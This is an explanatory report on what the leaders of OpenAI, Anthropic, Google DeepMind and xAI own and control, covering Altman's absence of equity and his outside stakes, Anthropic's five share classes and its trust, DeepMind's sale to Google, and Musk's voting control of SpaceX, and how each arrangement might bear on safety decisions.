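# What the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI own, and whether it bears on safety

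## Why does it matter what an AI company's leader owns, and why does OpenAI's chief executive own almost nothing?

The leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, four of the leading AI developers, differ widely in what they own. Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, holds no shares in the company directly. Anthropic, which makes Claude, has seven co-founders who each hold a small percentage. Google DeepMind's leaders are employees of Google's parent company, Alphabet. Elon Musk owns a large part of SpaceX, which absorbed his AI company xAI in February 2026. Some people who worry about AI safety expect an owner to guard the company against disaster, while others expect an owner to rush a system out before a rival does.

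Equity is an ownership share in a company, held as stock or as a right to receive stock. A share carries economic rights, which entitle the holder to part of the company's value through dividends, a sale or a rising price. It usually also carries voting rights, which let the holder vote on directors and major decisions. Directors hire and dismiss the chief executive, so a leader with enough votes is also protected from dismissal.

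If every share has one vote, shareholders' votes are proportional to their financial stakes. Dual-class stock changes this by giving some shares more votes than others, usually so that founders keep control. Suppose a company has 100 shares, and the founder's ten carry ten votes each while the other 90 carry one. The founder collects a tenth of any dividend but casts 100 of the 190 votes, about 53%. If that company lists on a stock exchange, it is a controlled company, meaning that one holder or group has more than half the votes for directors, and it is exempt from some of the exchange's rules. A leader can also be protected from dismissal without having any votes. OpenAI's board removed Altman in November 2023, when he had no shares to vote, but he returned five days later after employees protested.

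Ownership bears on safety because delaying a release or halting a model's training costs money. Economic rights affect how much of that cost the leader bears, and voting rights affect whether anyone else can take the decision away from them.

### The founders' dispute of 2017

OpenAI's founders fought over ownership and control before the company had a product to sell. They had set it up as a nonprofit in 2015, but by the summer of 2017 they had concluded that their research would need billions of dollars of computing power, and they agreed to create a for-profit company. Musk, then the largest donor, wanted to own most of it and be its chief executive. Shivon Zilis, his liaison with the others, wrote that he sounded "fairly non-negotiable" on a stake of 50 to 60%, in a message that OpenAI (2024) published during its legal fight with him.

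Musk wanted a lasting majority of the equity but, by his account, only a temporary majority of the board's votes. The investors' round, which he would dominate, would appoint four directors, and the common shareholders would elect three, who in practice would be Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever. Musk wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control" but that this would change quickly as the board grew. On a board of sixteen, his four seats would give him a quarter of the votes, which he called his minimum comfort level.

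Brockman and Sutskever did not believe that Musk's control would be temporary. In an email of September 20, 2017, they told him that the structure gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI" (artificial general intelligence, roughly a system as capable as people across most kinds of work). They offered to give up their own equity and personal control and to make themselves "easily firable" if that would keep him. They also wrote that the prospect of a financial return in two or three years had been driving their decisions, and that they had not pressed the question of control because they thought their equity was good enough. This is a single email, written to repair a negotiation, but it is unusually direct evidence from the time that an expected stake had made two leaders of an AI developer careless about who would control the technology.

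Musk ended the talks that day, and he left the board in 2018. OpenAI chose which messages to publish, so the selection favors its side, though ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil* describes the same objection from the court record. Altman later testified that Musk would not sign a contract making his control temporary. According to Altman's testimony in Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026), Musk said something about passing that control to his children when he was asked what would happen to it after he died. Musk argued in court that he had been the biggest backer, with roughly $38 million, and that his equity should have reflected it. OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) gives another of his reasons, which was that he had lacked full control in the past and it had gone badly for him.

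### How Altman came to hold nothing

In 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary under the nonprofit's control, and Altman took no stake in it. Senator John Kennedy asked him at a Senate hearing in May 2023 whether he made a lot of money. Altman answered that his pay covered health insurance and that he had no equity in OpenAI (Hendrix 2023, *Transcript*).

*Sam Altman says he doesn’t need equity in $27 billion OpenAI* (Robison, 2023) reports that Altman, who sat on the nonprofit's board, initially went without a stake to preserve its majority of independent directors. The board was required to have that majority, and independent directors could have no financial interest in the company. The logic is that directors who stand to gain from a product will find it harder to vote against releasing it. But the rule allowed a minority of directors to hold stakes, so it doesn't fully explain why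 the chief executive had to go without one. Altman also said in 2023 that he already had "enough money" and that the job gave him impact and an interesting life. Paul Graham, his mentor and the founder of the startup incubator Y Combinator, suggested "he likes power" as another possible reason.

Investors were less comfortable with Altman's lack of equity. Startup founders normally hold large stakes, and the venture capitalist Karthee Madasamy told Fortune (2024) that it was odd for Altman to have none and would be normal for him to get some. In September 2024, as OpenAI planned a new structure, Bloomberg reported that the company was considering giving him a 7% stake, worth about $10 billion at the $150 billion valuation it was then seeking. Altman told employees that there were no current plans for a "giant equity stake". *Sam Altman denies reports he will get a gargantuan equity stake*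 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024) reports that the board's chair, Bret Taylor, said directors had discussed whether equity for Altman would help the company and its mission, but had not settled on a figure or made a decision.

On October 28, 2025, OpenAI's for-profit became a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. Altman got no stake in it, as Sophia reported that day in *OpenAI says CEO Altman will not get a stake*. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, took 26%. Microsoft held roughly 27%, and current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%.

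Microsoft owns a larger share than the Foundation by those percentages, but the Foundation controls the company's board. OpenAI's *Our structure* explains that the Foundation has special voting rights, held by no other shareholder, which let it appoint every director of the company and replace them at any time. Altman has one of the eight seats on the Foundation's own board. A committee of that board can halt the release of a model. Tyler Whitmer, interviewed in 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI*, doubts that the committee's four members would do so under commercial pressure. His doubt has some basis in the design, because nearly all the Foundation's directors initially sat on the company's board as well.

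The Foundation also has a large financial interest in OpenAI, so the charity stands to gain from a release even though the individual directors who govern it may not. It holds shares and a warrant, which is a contractual right to more shares if OpenAI's share price rises more than tenfold over fifteen years. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) puts the shares at $140.2 billion and the additional rights at $26.8 billion at the end of 2025.

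In a Vanity Fair interview published in October 2026, a year after the restructuring, Altman called going without equity a mistake and a "big trust-destroying thing", because most people do not think about the world that way. Dina (2026), in *Sam Altman says the OpenAI share price will come second*, also reports that when the interviewer asked if he did the job for power, he said that "would be closer to true", though he went on to talk about interesting work and leaving a mark. The remark about trust makes sense next to Graham's from 2023. If money does not explain why someone runs OpenAI, people look for another motive, which they may like less.

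Altman holds what he calls a "tiny, tiny sliver" of OpenAI through an early investment by Y Combinator, which he once ran, and he confirmed this indirect interest in court. His salary is also small. Business Today's *Sam Altman's outside bets raise fresh conflict questions as OpenAI nears IPO* (2026) gives $66,000 for 2024, but Fore (2026), in *OpenAI is paying workers $1.5 million in stock-based compensation on average*, gives $76,001.

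### No equity, but a financial interest

Altman is nevertheless a billionaire, and much of his money is in companies that do business with OpenAI. In May 2026, during the trial of Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Musk's lawyer showed the court a list of Altman's stakes in nine such companies. The stakes were worth more than $2 billion at the end of 2025, according to The Star's *OpenAI chief Altman has over $2 billion stake in companies* (2026). The largest were $1.7 billion in Helion, a nuclear fusion company, $633 million in the payments company Stripe, and $258 million in Retro Biosciences, which works on aging. Forbes put his fortune at about $4 billion.

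A stake in a supplier rewards different behavior from a stake in OpenAI. An OpenAI shareholder gains when the company buys cheaply and earns a profit, while a Helion shareholder gains when OpenAI signs a large contract for power, whether or not it is good for OpenAI.

Helion is the best-documented case. Business Today, summarizing a Wall Street Journal investigation, reports that Altman proposed that OpenAI put about $500 million into a funding round valuing Helion at around $35 billion, more than six times its previous valuation. Helion was then short of cash and behind on its technical commitments. If the $1.7 billion figure for Altman's stake in the court exhibit is based on the earlier valuation, a sixfold rise would have made the stake worth roughly $10 billion on paper, about as much as the rumored 7% of OpenAI would have been worth in 2024. Altman recused himself from the formal decision,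 but his advocacy made some employees uneasy. Some avoided the internal channel set up for discussing the deal in case their messages became evidence. OpenAI declined to invest but signed an agreement giving it the right to buy up to 50 gigawatts of Helion's power by 2035, and Helion has since cited the contract to prospective investors. Helion later sought a smaller round at a $15 billion valuation, still more than double the old one.

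The Journal also found that Altman had proposed having OpenAI buy or take control of Stoke Space, a rocket company his husband had invested in through the family office. People close to OpenAI said those talks were no longer active.

Some of the directors who removed Altman in 2023 felt they knew too little about his investments to judge how he might profit from OpenAI's deals. The board that replaced them tightened the company's conflict-of-interest policies and set up an audit committee, but OpenAI never published the details. In May 2026 the House Oversight Committee (2026) asked for the policies, the audit committee's records and a briefing. Several Republican state attorneys general asked the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, to investigate. They accused Altman of "self-dealing" and argued that his interests were only loosely tied to the company's because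 he had no direct equity.

OpenAI's answer is that Altman discloses his outside interests and recuses himself when they conflict with his job. PYMNTS's *Sam Altman’s Investments Face Scrutiny From Oversight Committee* reports that Taylor testified Altman had been "forthright" about his ties to other companies. Altman told the court that he stayed out of discussions where he might have a conflict, which he described as routine corporate practice, according to Outlook Business. The Helion vote is evidence that the rule can work, since OpenAI turned down a deal its chief executive wanted. But recusal covers particular contracts, not the strategy that creates the need for them. GeekWire reports that Altman acknowledged in court that "a huge percentage" of his time at OpenAI goes to securing energy and computing power, work he was doing while he chaired Helion's board. He left that board in March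 2026.

### What his colleagues hold

Altman's position is an exception inside OpenAI. Its president, Brockman, testified at the trial that his stake was worth nearly $30 billion and that he had invested no money of his own, as Newsday (2026) reported. That is about 3.5% of the company at its $852 billion valuation. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Lawyer Pushes OpenAI’s Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026) describes Brockman as one of the largest individual shareholders. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, asked him why he had not donated most of the stake to the nonprofit, and confronted him with a journal entry from 2017: "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" Brockman had signed the email offering to give up his equity that same year. Park's *Chi è Greg Brockman, il cofondatore di OpenAI* (2026) reports that Forbes valued his fortune at $25.5 billion in September 2026, well above Altman's.

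OpenAI's employees also own a lot of its stock. Fore reports that stock pay averaged $1.5 million per person across about 4,000 employees in 2025, about six times the inflation-adjusted figure for Google when it went public. The total was around $6 billion. Any restraint that comes from the chief executive having no shares doesn't extend to his staff, whose savings depend on the share price.

In his lawsuit, Musk accused Altman and Brockman of enriching themselves by abandoning the nonprofit's purpose, and he asked the court to remove them and undo the restructuring. The jury found in May 2026 that he had sued too late, and the judge dismissed the case, according to ABC News' *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026). The disclosures about who owns what therefore remain testimony and exhibits, and the jury did not decide whether anyone's stake had influenced a decision.

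A stock market listing would force OpenAI to disclose more, including its dealings with companies in which its executives have an interest. OpenAI filed confidentially for one in June 2026. Dina (2026) reported in *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says* that the finance chief, Sarah Friar, told staff in August to expect a listing in 2027 or sooner. In September Altman ruled out 2026, calling it an "ill-advised moment" and citing safety and alignment work, according to Stan (2026) in *Sam Altman rules out an OpenAI listing in 2026*. A chief executive without shares loses little directly by saying that. OpenAI also had commercial reasons to wait, because its losses were widening and Anthropic had overtaken it on revenue. Kitson (2026) reported in *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027* that Brockman said in November the company expected to be ready in 2027. Altman says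 the nonprofit will still govern OpenAI after it lists. No grant of stock to him had come to light by early December.

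## What do Anthropic's founders own, and what can its trust do about them?

Anthropic's founders own far more of their company than Altman does of his, and their stakes are nearly equal. Seven people who had quit OpenAI founded the company in January 2021. According to Anthropic's October 2026 prospectus for its initial public offering (IPO), each of them had between 232 and 244 million shares. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*, estimates that this is about 1.4% of the company each and roughly 10% together. The estimate uses a "fully diluted" total of 16.9 billion shares, which includes shares Anthropic has promised but not yet issued.

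Dario Amodei, the chief executive, has the second-smallest stake of the seven. His sister Daniela Amodei is president and chairs the board. The others are Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Chris Olah. Benjamin Mann has also been at Anthropic since it began, and people often call him a co-founder, but the prospectus does not include him in the group or disclose his stake.

Anthropic priced its shares at $83 on November 18, 2026, and they began trading on the Nasdaq exchange the next day. Anthropic (2026) put the total sale at 1.127 billion shares for about $93.5 billion. Seven companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, bought another $26 billion of non-voting stock at the same price. Bercea, in *Anthropic IPO*, reports from the final prospectus that the founders together sold 23.65 million shares, about 1.4% of what they held, for just under $2 billion. Even if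 they expect bad news, they cannot sell most of the rest until Anthropic reports its results for the third quarter of 2027 or until November 18, 2027, whichever comes first.

### The pledge to give away 80%

Each of the seven founders has pledged to give 80% of their Anthropic equity to charity. Dario Amodei's 240.6 million shares were worth about $20 billion at the offer price. If the pledge covers his whole stake, he will give away about $16 billion and keep about $4 billion, which is roughly Forbes's estimate of Altman's entire fortune.

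Fulfilling the pledge would also reduce how much Amodei loses when the share price falls. If Anthropic delayed a model and its shares lost a tenth of their value, he would be $2 billion poorer on paper today, but only $400 million poorer if he had already given the 80% away. The charities he chose would bear the other $1.6 billion if they still held the stock, and he may care about their loss too.

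It is unclear whether anyone could hold the founders to the pledge. Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026), which carries a Reuters report, says the pledge is in the IPO filing but mentions no contract or deadline. Amodei has already put a further 4.6 million shares into donor-advised funds, charitable accounts whose donors recommend where the money goes. He no longer owns those shares, but Lichtenberg says he still votes them under proxy agreements.

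### Five classes of shares

Anthropic has five classes of stock, three of which exist only to assign votes. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) sets out their terms, which the company kept in its last amendment before pricing the shares.

| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Economic rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | General shareholder matters, one vote per share, up to 49.9% of the total | Yes |
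| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote | Yes, the same as Class A |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Electing and removing a majority of the directors | None |
| F | A company of the seven co-founders (one share) | General shareholder matters, with 50.1% of the votes, including the election of the remaining directors | None |
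| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | None |

Class N stock lets Anthropic raise very large sums from its suppliers without giving them votes. According to Bercea, Amazon's Class N shares are 14.6% of the company's outstanding stock, more than the seven founders own together. If Amazon sells them to an unaffiliated buyer, they generally become Class A shares and gain votes. A charitable fund that Anthropic set up in October 2026 holds roughly another 5% of the company in Class N stock.

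Public shareholders get votes, but Anthropic warns in its prospectus that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a vote or an election. Issuing more Class A stock does not change this, because the founders' 50.1% stays the same however many shares the company sells.

### How the founders use their majority

The founders hold the Class F share through a limited liability company, the Founder LLC, and a majority of them decides how to vote it. If four founders supported a shareholder proposal and three opposed it, all of the share's 50.1% of the votes would go in favor. The proposal would pass even if every public shareholder voted against it, though those four founders would together own less than 6% of the company.

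If the founders can't reach a majority, the Class F votes follow the split among Class A shareholders. For example, if three founders support a proposal, three oppose it and one abstains, and the Class A votes divide 70 to 30 against, the Class F votes divide the same way and the proposal fails. So a deadlock among the founders is one of the few situations in which public shareholders decide the outcome.

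*Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that a founder can give away 98% of their shares and still have a part in the controlling vote. Ya Libnan lists selling too many shares among the reasons a founder can lose their place in the LLC, so the founders probably have to keep about 2% of their original holdings. For Dario Amodei that would be 4.8 million shares, worth $400 million at the offer price. The charitable pledge would cut his financial interest in Anthropic by four fifths but leave him with ten times that many shares, so he could honor it in full without losing any influence over the Class F share.

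Founders also leave the LLC if they quit the company, die or are removed for "cause". The Class F share lapses once the LLC has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. According to the Reuters report, "successors" also count toward that minimum, so the share may outlast the original seven founders. No founder controls the share alone, whereas Musk holds most of the votes at SpaceX.

When the share lapses, the board will divide into three groups of similar size serving three-year terms, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. Companies once used staggered boards like this to fend off hostile takeovers, because a buyer cannot replace all the directors in a single election. Public shareholders would finally have votes that counted, but they would need several years to replace the whole board.

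### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

The trust is older than the founders' special share. Anthropic created it in 2023, when it closed its third large funding round, and gave it all the stock in a new class, Class T. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes the original plan, under which the trustees would elect more of the directors over time. They now elect four of the seven directors.

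The trust has five seats, reserved for people with no financial interest in Anthropic. Its chair is Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. The other trustees include Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, who joined in the summer of 2026; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist, who joined that October. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their successors, though the founders helped choose the first trustees.

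The fifth seat was empty when Stubbs joined. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* that the seat's last occupant, the former California judge Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, left in August to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. A rule against holding a financial interest is weaker if a trustee can move straight into a senior post at the company the trust is meant to check, though nothing suggests that the prospect of the job affected Cuéllar's work as a trustee.

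The legal scholar Kevin Frazier, quoted in *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), calls the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". He thinks the founders' part in choosing the first trustees could help preserve the company's mission or cast doubt on the trustees' independence. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, worries that the trust still looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". None of the four trustees comes from AI safety research, which partly supports his view.

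The trustees advise Anthropic's leaders on major decisions, especially those involving AI's risks. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the prospectus explicitly denies them authority over daily management and strategy. Before the listing, the company's charter also required Anthropic to give the trust advance notice of certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. Advance notice gives the trustees time to act through their directors, but does not let them veto the action.

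### Who could dismiss Dario Amodei?

Public shareholders could not dismiss Amodei, because they can't elect a director over the founders' objection. To dismiss him, the trustees would have to work through the board, which supervises the company's management.

With every seat filled, the four directors elected by the trust could outvote the other three and replace the chief executive. If those four refused, the trustees could replace them with directors who would. The founders' 50.1% would not protect him at this stage, because the Class F share has no vote on those four seats.

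He could still be a director afterwards. He and Daniela Amodei hold two of the three seats that the founders' votes decide, and the founders could re-elect him as long as a majority supported him. If he also lost his place in the LLC, the other six would still control the 50.1%.

The listing gave the founders more power on the board and investors less. Until then, holders of preferred stock, the kind that venture investors usually buy, had elected their own director, Yasmin Razavi, which left the founders with two seats. Now the Class F and Class A shareholders together elect three directors, so the founders can choose all three.

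The trust's majority on the board also depends on keeping its seats filled. The pseudonymous loops (2026), who examined the charter in early October, reports in *Anthropic's corporate structure* that one of the trust's four seats had been empty since Jay Kreps resigned in May. The trust's other directors were Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan. With one seat vacant, the board could split three against three, and under that charter the chief executive broke ties unless he had a conflict of interest. Amodei could therefore have used that vote to settle a disputed decision about releasing a model, but not to save his own job.

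Such a decision also might not reach the board. Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee, whose members in October were Narasimhan and Liddell. An OpenAI committee is explicitly authorized to halt a release, but Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he did not think he had seen anything that explicitly required Anthropic's management to defer to its board on a question like that. The trustees can replace directors who handle safety badly, but by then the model may already be in use.

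### Can the founders overrule the trust?

The oldest objection to the trust is that shareholders can take its powers away. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an early critique, cited Anthropic's statement that a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent. Anthropic had not said how large a supermajority was needed. The critique suggested that a few investors, perhaps Amazon and Google, might hold enough stock to provide much of it.

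Longterm Wiki, in an entry checked by software, gives thresholds from a version of the charter that predates the listing. Under that version, changing the trust required approval from the holders of either 75% of the founders' voting common stock or 85% of all voting power. If those figures are right, anyone with more than 15% of the votes could have blocked the second route, and investors would probably have needed support from founders or employees.

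According to loops, by October 2026 the charter no longer let shareholders override the trust. Converting the Class T share into ordinary stock required the trust's consent as well as large majorities of several other classes. loops concluded that any way to dissolve the trust had to be in the trust's own agreement, which Anthropic had not published. A separate voting agreement, also unpublished, might have restricted how the trustees chose directors. For three years, outsiders had been asked to rely on the trust as a safeguard without being able to read its terms.

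Amazon and Google are now much less of a worry because their Class N shares carry no ordinary votes. The founders are now the more likely threat. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the prospectus as allowing the founders to largely run Anthropic indefinitely, and allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust.

That reading fits the purpose of Class E. The founders decide ordinary elections, so employees' Class E votes matter only on what Popular AI calls "specified protections", which probably include rules about the trust. Stokel-Walker also reports that changing the structure would take substantial agreement among several parties. On this account, the founders cannot abolish the trust's powers alone, but they could do it without the trustees' permission if enough of the staff agreed.

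A lot therefore depends on how Anthropic's roughly 5,300 employees would vote. Many own stock and would lose money if the trust held back a profitable model. But some joined because of Anthropic's stated concern for safety, and they could side with the trustees. In the nearest precedent, in November 2023, OpenAI's employees sided with their chief executive. They had no formal vote, but their protests helped bring Altman back within days. Anthropic's employees could also protest, and they would have votes.

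Some scholars think a trust like this could be too strong. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, compare the people who guard the missions of OpenAI and Anthropic with the independent board that Unilever accepted at its ice cream subsidiary, Ben & Jerry's. They argue that the board harmed investors and achieved the opposite of its own mission. In their view, this risk can explain why Anthropic's designers included a "kill switch" that lets a supermajority of investors fire the trustees. This leaves a dilemma for anyone designing such a trust, because whoever can remove bad trustees can usually also remove good ones they find inconvenient. The paper came out in May 2026, before Anthropic rewrote its share structure.

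Anthropic argues that directors need someone to answer to other than shareholders. In *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, it says it wanted directors with the incentives to balance profit against the public benefit at "key junctures", when its decisions would have effects far beyond the company. It defends the founders' share on similar grounds, calling the seven founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". Its prospectus also says that its structure may lead to decisions that conflict with its financial interests and reduce the value of its stock.

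These are good reasons to shield the company from its investors, but weaker reasons to shield the founders from the trust. If investors demanded an unsafe release, the founders and the trust, who together choose the whole board, could both refuse. But only the trust could stop the founders if they wanted the release themselves. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough of the founders have left.

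## What do the leaders of Google DeepMind and xAI own?

Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, is an employee whose boss can dismiss him. Elon Musk, who controls xAI through SpaceX, cannot be removed from his job unless he votes for it. Anthropic's founders fall between the two, because they hold most of the general votes but a trust elects most of the board.

### What DeepMind's founders sold

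Hassabis once owned part of DeepMind, which he founded in London in 2010 with Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman. Its early investors included Peter Thiel and Musk. *DeepMind and Google*, a magazine article about the struggle between the two companies, reports that Google bought DeepMind for $600 million in January 2014 and that Thiel and other early investors made a 5,000% return. If Thiel made that return on all of the £1.4 million he invested, he received about £70 million.

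Any rise in DeepMind's value after the sale went to Google. The price for the entire company was about 3% of what Dario Amodei's stake in Anthropic was worth when Anthropic went public.

The founders also wanted promises about how Google would use their work. By their later accounts, they made the sale conditional on an ethics board and a ban on military use. But a parent company's promise to a subsidiary it wholly owns is hard to enforce, because the parent controls both sides of the agreement. The ethics board is an example. By 2021 the board that was to review DeepMind's work consisted mostly of Google executives, according to Singh (2021), in *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?*

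### The attempt to get control back

DeepMind's leaders spent years negotiating with Google for more independence. They proposed a partial spinout and also a legal structure of the kind nonprofits use. According to The Verge Today's summary of a Wall Street Journal report, they reasoned that a single company should not control AI as powerful as what they were trying to build. They were asking for control more than money, since a nonprofit structure would not normally have given them shares to sell.

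Google ended the talks in April 2021. It was paying for DeepMind's large losses, so independence might have left Google funding a laboratory it could no longer direct. The founders had no votes to bargain with. They could threaten to leave, but Google would have kept the company and its technology. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI research group, Google Brain, under Hassabis.

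### Paid in Alphabet stock

Google pays its senior staff largely in Alphabet stock units, which turn into shares over several years. These are normally Class C shares, which carry no votes, so even a very large holding would give Hassabis no say in who sits on Alphabet's board.

Outsiders cannot easily work out how much Alphabet stock Hassabis owns. US rules require a listed company to publish the pay of its chief executive, its finance chief and its three other best-paid executive officers, along with the shares that they and the directors own. Through 2025, Hassabis was not in that group at Alphabet. DeepMind's British subsidiary files accounts, but British rules for unlisted companies require only totals, such as total staff costs and the directors' combined pay, and not a list of who owns how much of the parent's stock.

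Hassabis also runs Isomorphic Labs, an Alphabet company that uses AI to design drugs. It raised $600 million in 2025, partly from investors outside Alphabet, so its shares are priced separately from Alphabet's. If Hassabis owns any, he would gain from Isomorphic's success much more directly than he does through his Alphabet stock.

Alphabet stock ties Demis Hassabis's wealth only weakly to his decisions at Google DeepMind. Suppose that delaying a new version of Gemini, Google's main AI model, cut the value of Alphabet's AI business by 10%, and that this business made up 20% of Alphabet's value. The shares would fall by 2%. An executive with $100 million of Alphabet stock would lose $2 million, compared with $10 million if the same stake were in a company that made only AI. The real difference is probably smaller, because Google's search and cloud businesses now depend on Gemini and a delay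 could hurt them too. But Google also owns part of Anthropic, so Alphabet's shareholders would recover a little of the loss if customers switched to Claude.

### Who can overrule Hassabis?

Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and Alphabet, can overrule Hassabis or dismiss him without asking shareholders. Alphabet's board can dismiss Pichai. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, can replace the board if they act together. As of 2025 they together had just over half of Alphabet's votes, though neither had a majority alone. They owned far less than half of the stock, but their Class B shares carried ten votes each.

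Google's two founders have the final say over Google DeepMind, though they do not run it. They have a large financial interest in Alphabet, and no outside trust can overrule them. Hassabis may still be hard to remove in practice, since researchers could follow him out, and OpenAI's board learned in 2023 how much that threat can matter. But this influence depends on his staff's loyalty, which he cannot count on in every dispute.

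### How xAI became part of SpaceX

Musk incorporated xAI in Nevada in March 2023 as a benefit corporation, that state's version of a public benefit corporation. The company had dropped the status by May 2024, while Musk was suing OpenAI for abandoning its nonprofit mission. The change probably had little effect on who controlled xAI, because generally only shareholders can sue a benefit corporation's directors for neglecting its public purpose, and Musk was the dominant shareholder.

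xAI acquired X, the social network formerly called Twitter, on March 28, 2025, and SpaceX acquired xAI on February 2, 2026. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), an amended version of its prospectus, describes both as transactions between companies "under common control". In other words, Musk controlled the buyer and the seller each time. The Next Web (2026) reports that the second deal, paid for entirely in stock, valued xAI at about $250 billion and SpaceX at $1 trillion.

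Like Hassabis, Musk holds his AI wealth inside a larger company. At those prices, xAI made up a fifth of SpaceX's value, and rockets and satellites made up the rest. This diversification does little to protect Musk because his stake is so large. If xAI lost a tenth of its value, SpaceX would fall by only 2%, but Musk would lose about $10 billion, roughly five times what Amodei would lose if Anthropic's shares fell by a tenth.

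SpaceX listed on June 12, 2026, and raised $85.7 billion, according to Reuters' *Musk discloses 48.4pc stake in SpaceX in regulatory filing* (2026).

### Does Musk own 42% or 48%?

News reports before the listing said Musk owned 41% or 42% of SpaceX's equity. In August 2026, a regulatory filing put his stake at 48.4%. The higher figure includes stock he may never be able to sell, and he hadn't bought a large block of shares in between.

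| Part of Musk's holding | Number of shares | Votes | Can he sell them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class A shares in trusts he controls | 849 million | One each | Yes, after a lock-up of just over a year |
| Class B shares in trusts he controls | 3.92 billion | Ten each | Yes, after the lock-up, but they become Class A |
| Class B shares from performance awards | 1.30 billion | Ten each, already | Only if SpaceX meets the targets |
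| Options to buy Class B shares | 350 million | None until he uses them | Only after he buys the shares |

All four rows add up to 6.42 billion shares, the total used to calculate the 48.4%. The first two rows add up to 4.77 billion, which was about 42% of the company before the offering and about 40% after it, if the award shares are left out of both Musk's holding and SpaceX's total. The lower figure is the better guide to what he can count on financially, though it is slightly too low. His options let him buy shares for about $8.40 each, and SpaceX expected to sell shares to the public for $135, so the options are worth nearly as much as the shares themselves.

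The figures for Musk's share of SpaceX's votes also depend on whether they include the votes he would have if he used his options. With those votes included, his share fell by less than one percentage point, from 85.1% to 84.4%, when SpaceX listed and sold more than half a billion new shares to the public. SpaceX's own figures are 85.1% before the listing and 82.4% after it, but the second leaves those votes out.

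### What the ten-vote shares do

Musk controls SpaceX through its Class B shares, of which he holds 91.6%. Each carries ten votes in ordinary decisions. Class B holders also vote separately to elect 51% of the directors, rounded up, which is five of the current eight. All shareholders vote together on the other three, and Musk has most of those votes too. Removing him as a director, chairman or chief executive requires a majority of the Class B shares.

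The Council of Institutional Investors (2026), which represents pension funds and other large shareholders, pointed out in a letter to the company that Class B holders can elect 51% of the board as long as a single Class B share exists. Class B shares normally turn into Class A when someone sells them, so a founder usually loses control gradually as he sells his stock. Musk's performance awards largely prevent this, because he can already vote the 1.30 billion award shares, though he has not yet earned any of them. If he sold every share in his trusts, the award shares would make up nearly three quarters of the remaining Class B. As long as he stayed at the company and kept the awards, he would still choose most of the board, and nobody else could dismiss him.

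Musk can also pass his Class B shares to family members or certain trusts, and the shares will keep their extra votes. SpaceX can issue new Class B shares only to him, his family and certain permitted entities. So he could leave control of SpaceX to his children. Altman says Musk once talked of doing the same with OpenAI.

SpaceX's prospectus describes no body comparable to Anthropic's trust. Shareholders elect all the directors. The board planned two committees, one for audit and one for pay and nominations. It can create others, but at the time of the listing no committee was responsible for deciding whether an AI model was safe to release. Five of the eight directors count as independent under the exchange's rules, including Luke Nosek, who was on DeepMind's board before Google bought it. This mostly means that they have no close business or employment ties to the company, and Musk can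 still replace any of them.

### What the performance awards reward

Musk's salary is $54,080. SpaceX's board has also granted him two performance awards, each of which requires a high market value and a major engineering achievement.

The larger award, from January 2026, is one billion Class B shares in 15 equal parts. The first part requires SpaceX to reach a market value of $500 billion, and each later part requires another $500 billion, up to $7.5 trillion. None of the shares become his until the company has also established a permanent colony on Mars with at least a million inhabitants.

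The other award began at xAI in November 2025 and originally depended only on the company's valuation. Musk met the first target before the merger and received 25 million Class A shares. In March 2026 the board canceled the award, including the shares he had already earned, and replaced it with 302 million Class B shares. These are divided into 12 parts, each tied to a market value target, from $1.065 trillion to $6.565 trillion. SpaceX must also build data centers outside Earth that can deliver 100 terawatts of computing per year. The prospectus cites an estimate that all the world's data centers will need 235 gigawatts in 2030, less than 1/400 of the award's target.

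Musk gave up stock worth about $3.4 billion on paper, and its 25 million votes, for a new award that depends on a target he may never reach. The new award contains about as many shares as all 12 parts of the old one combined. Its shares carry ten votes each from the start, for a total of about 3 billion.

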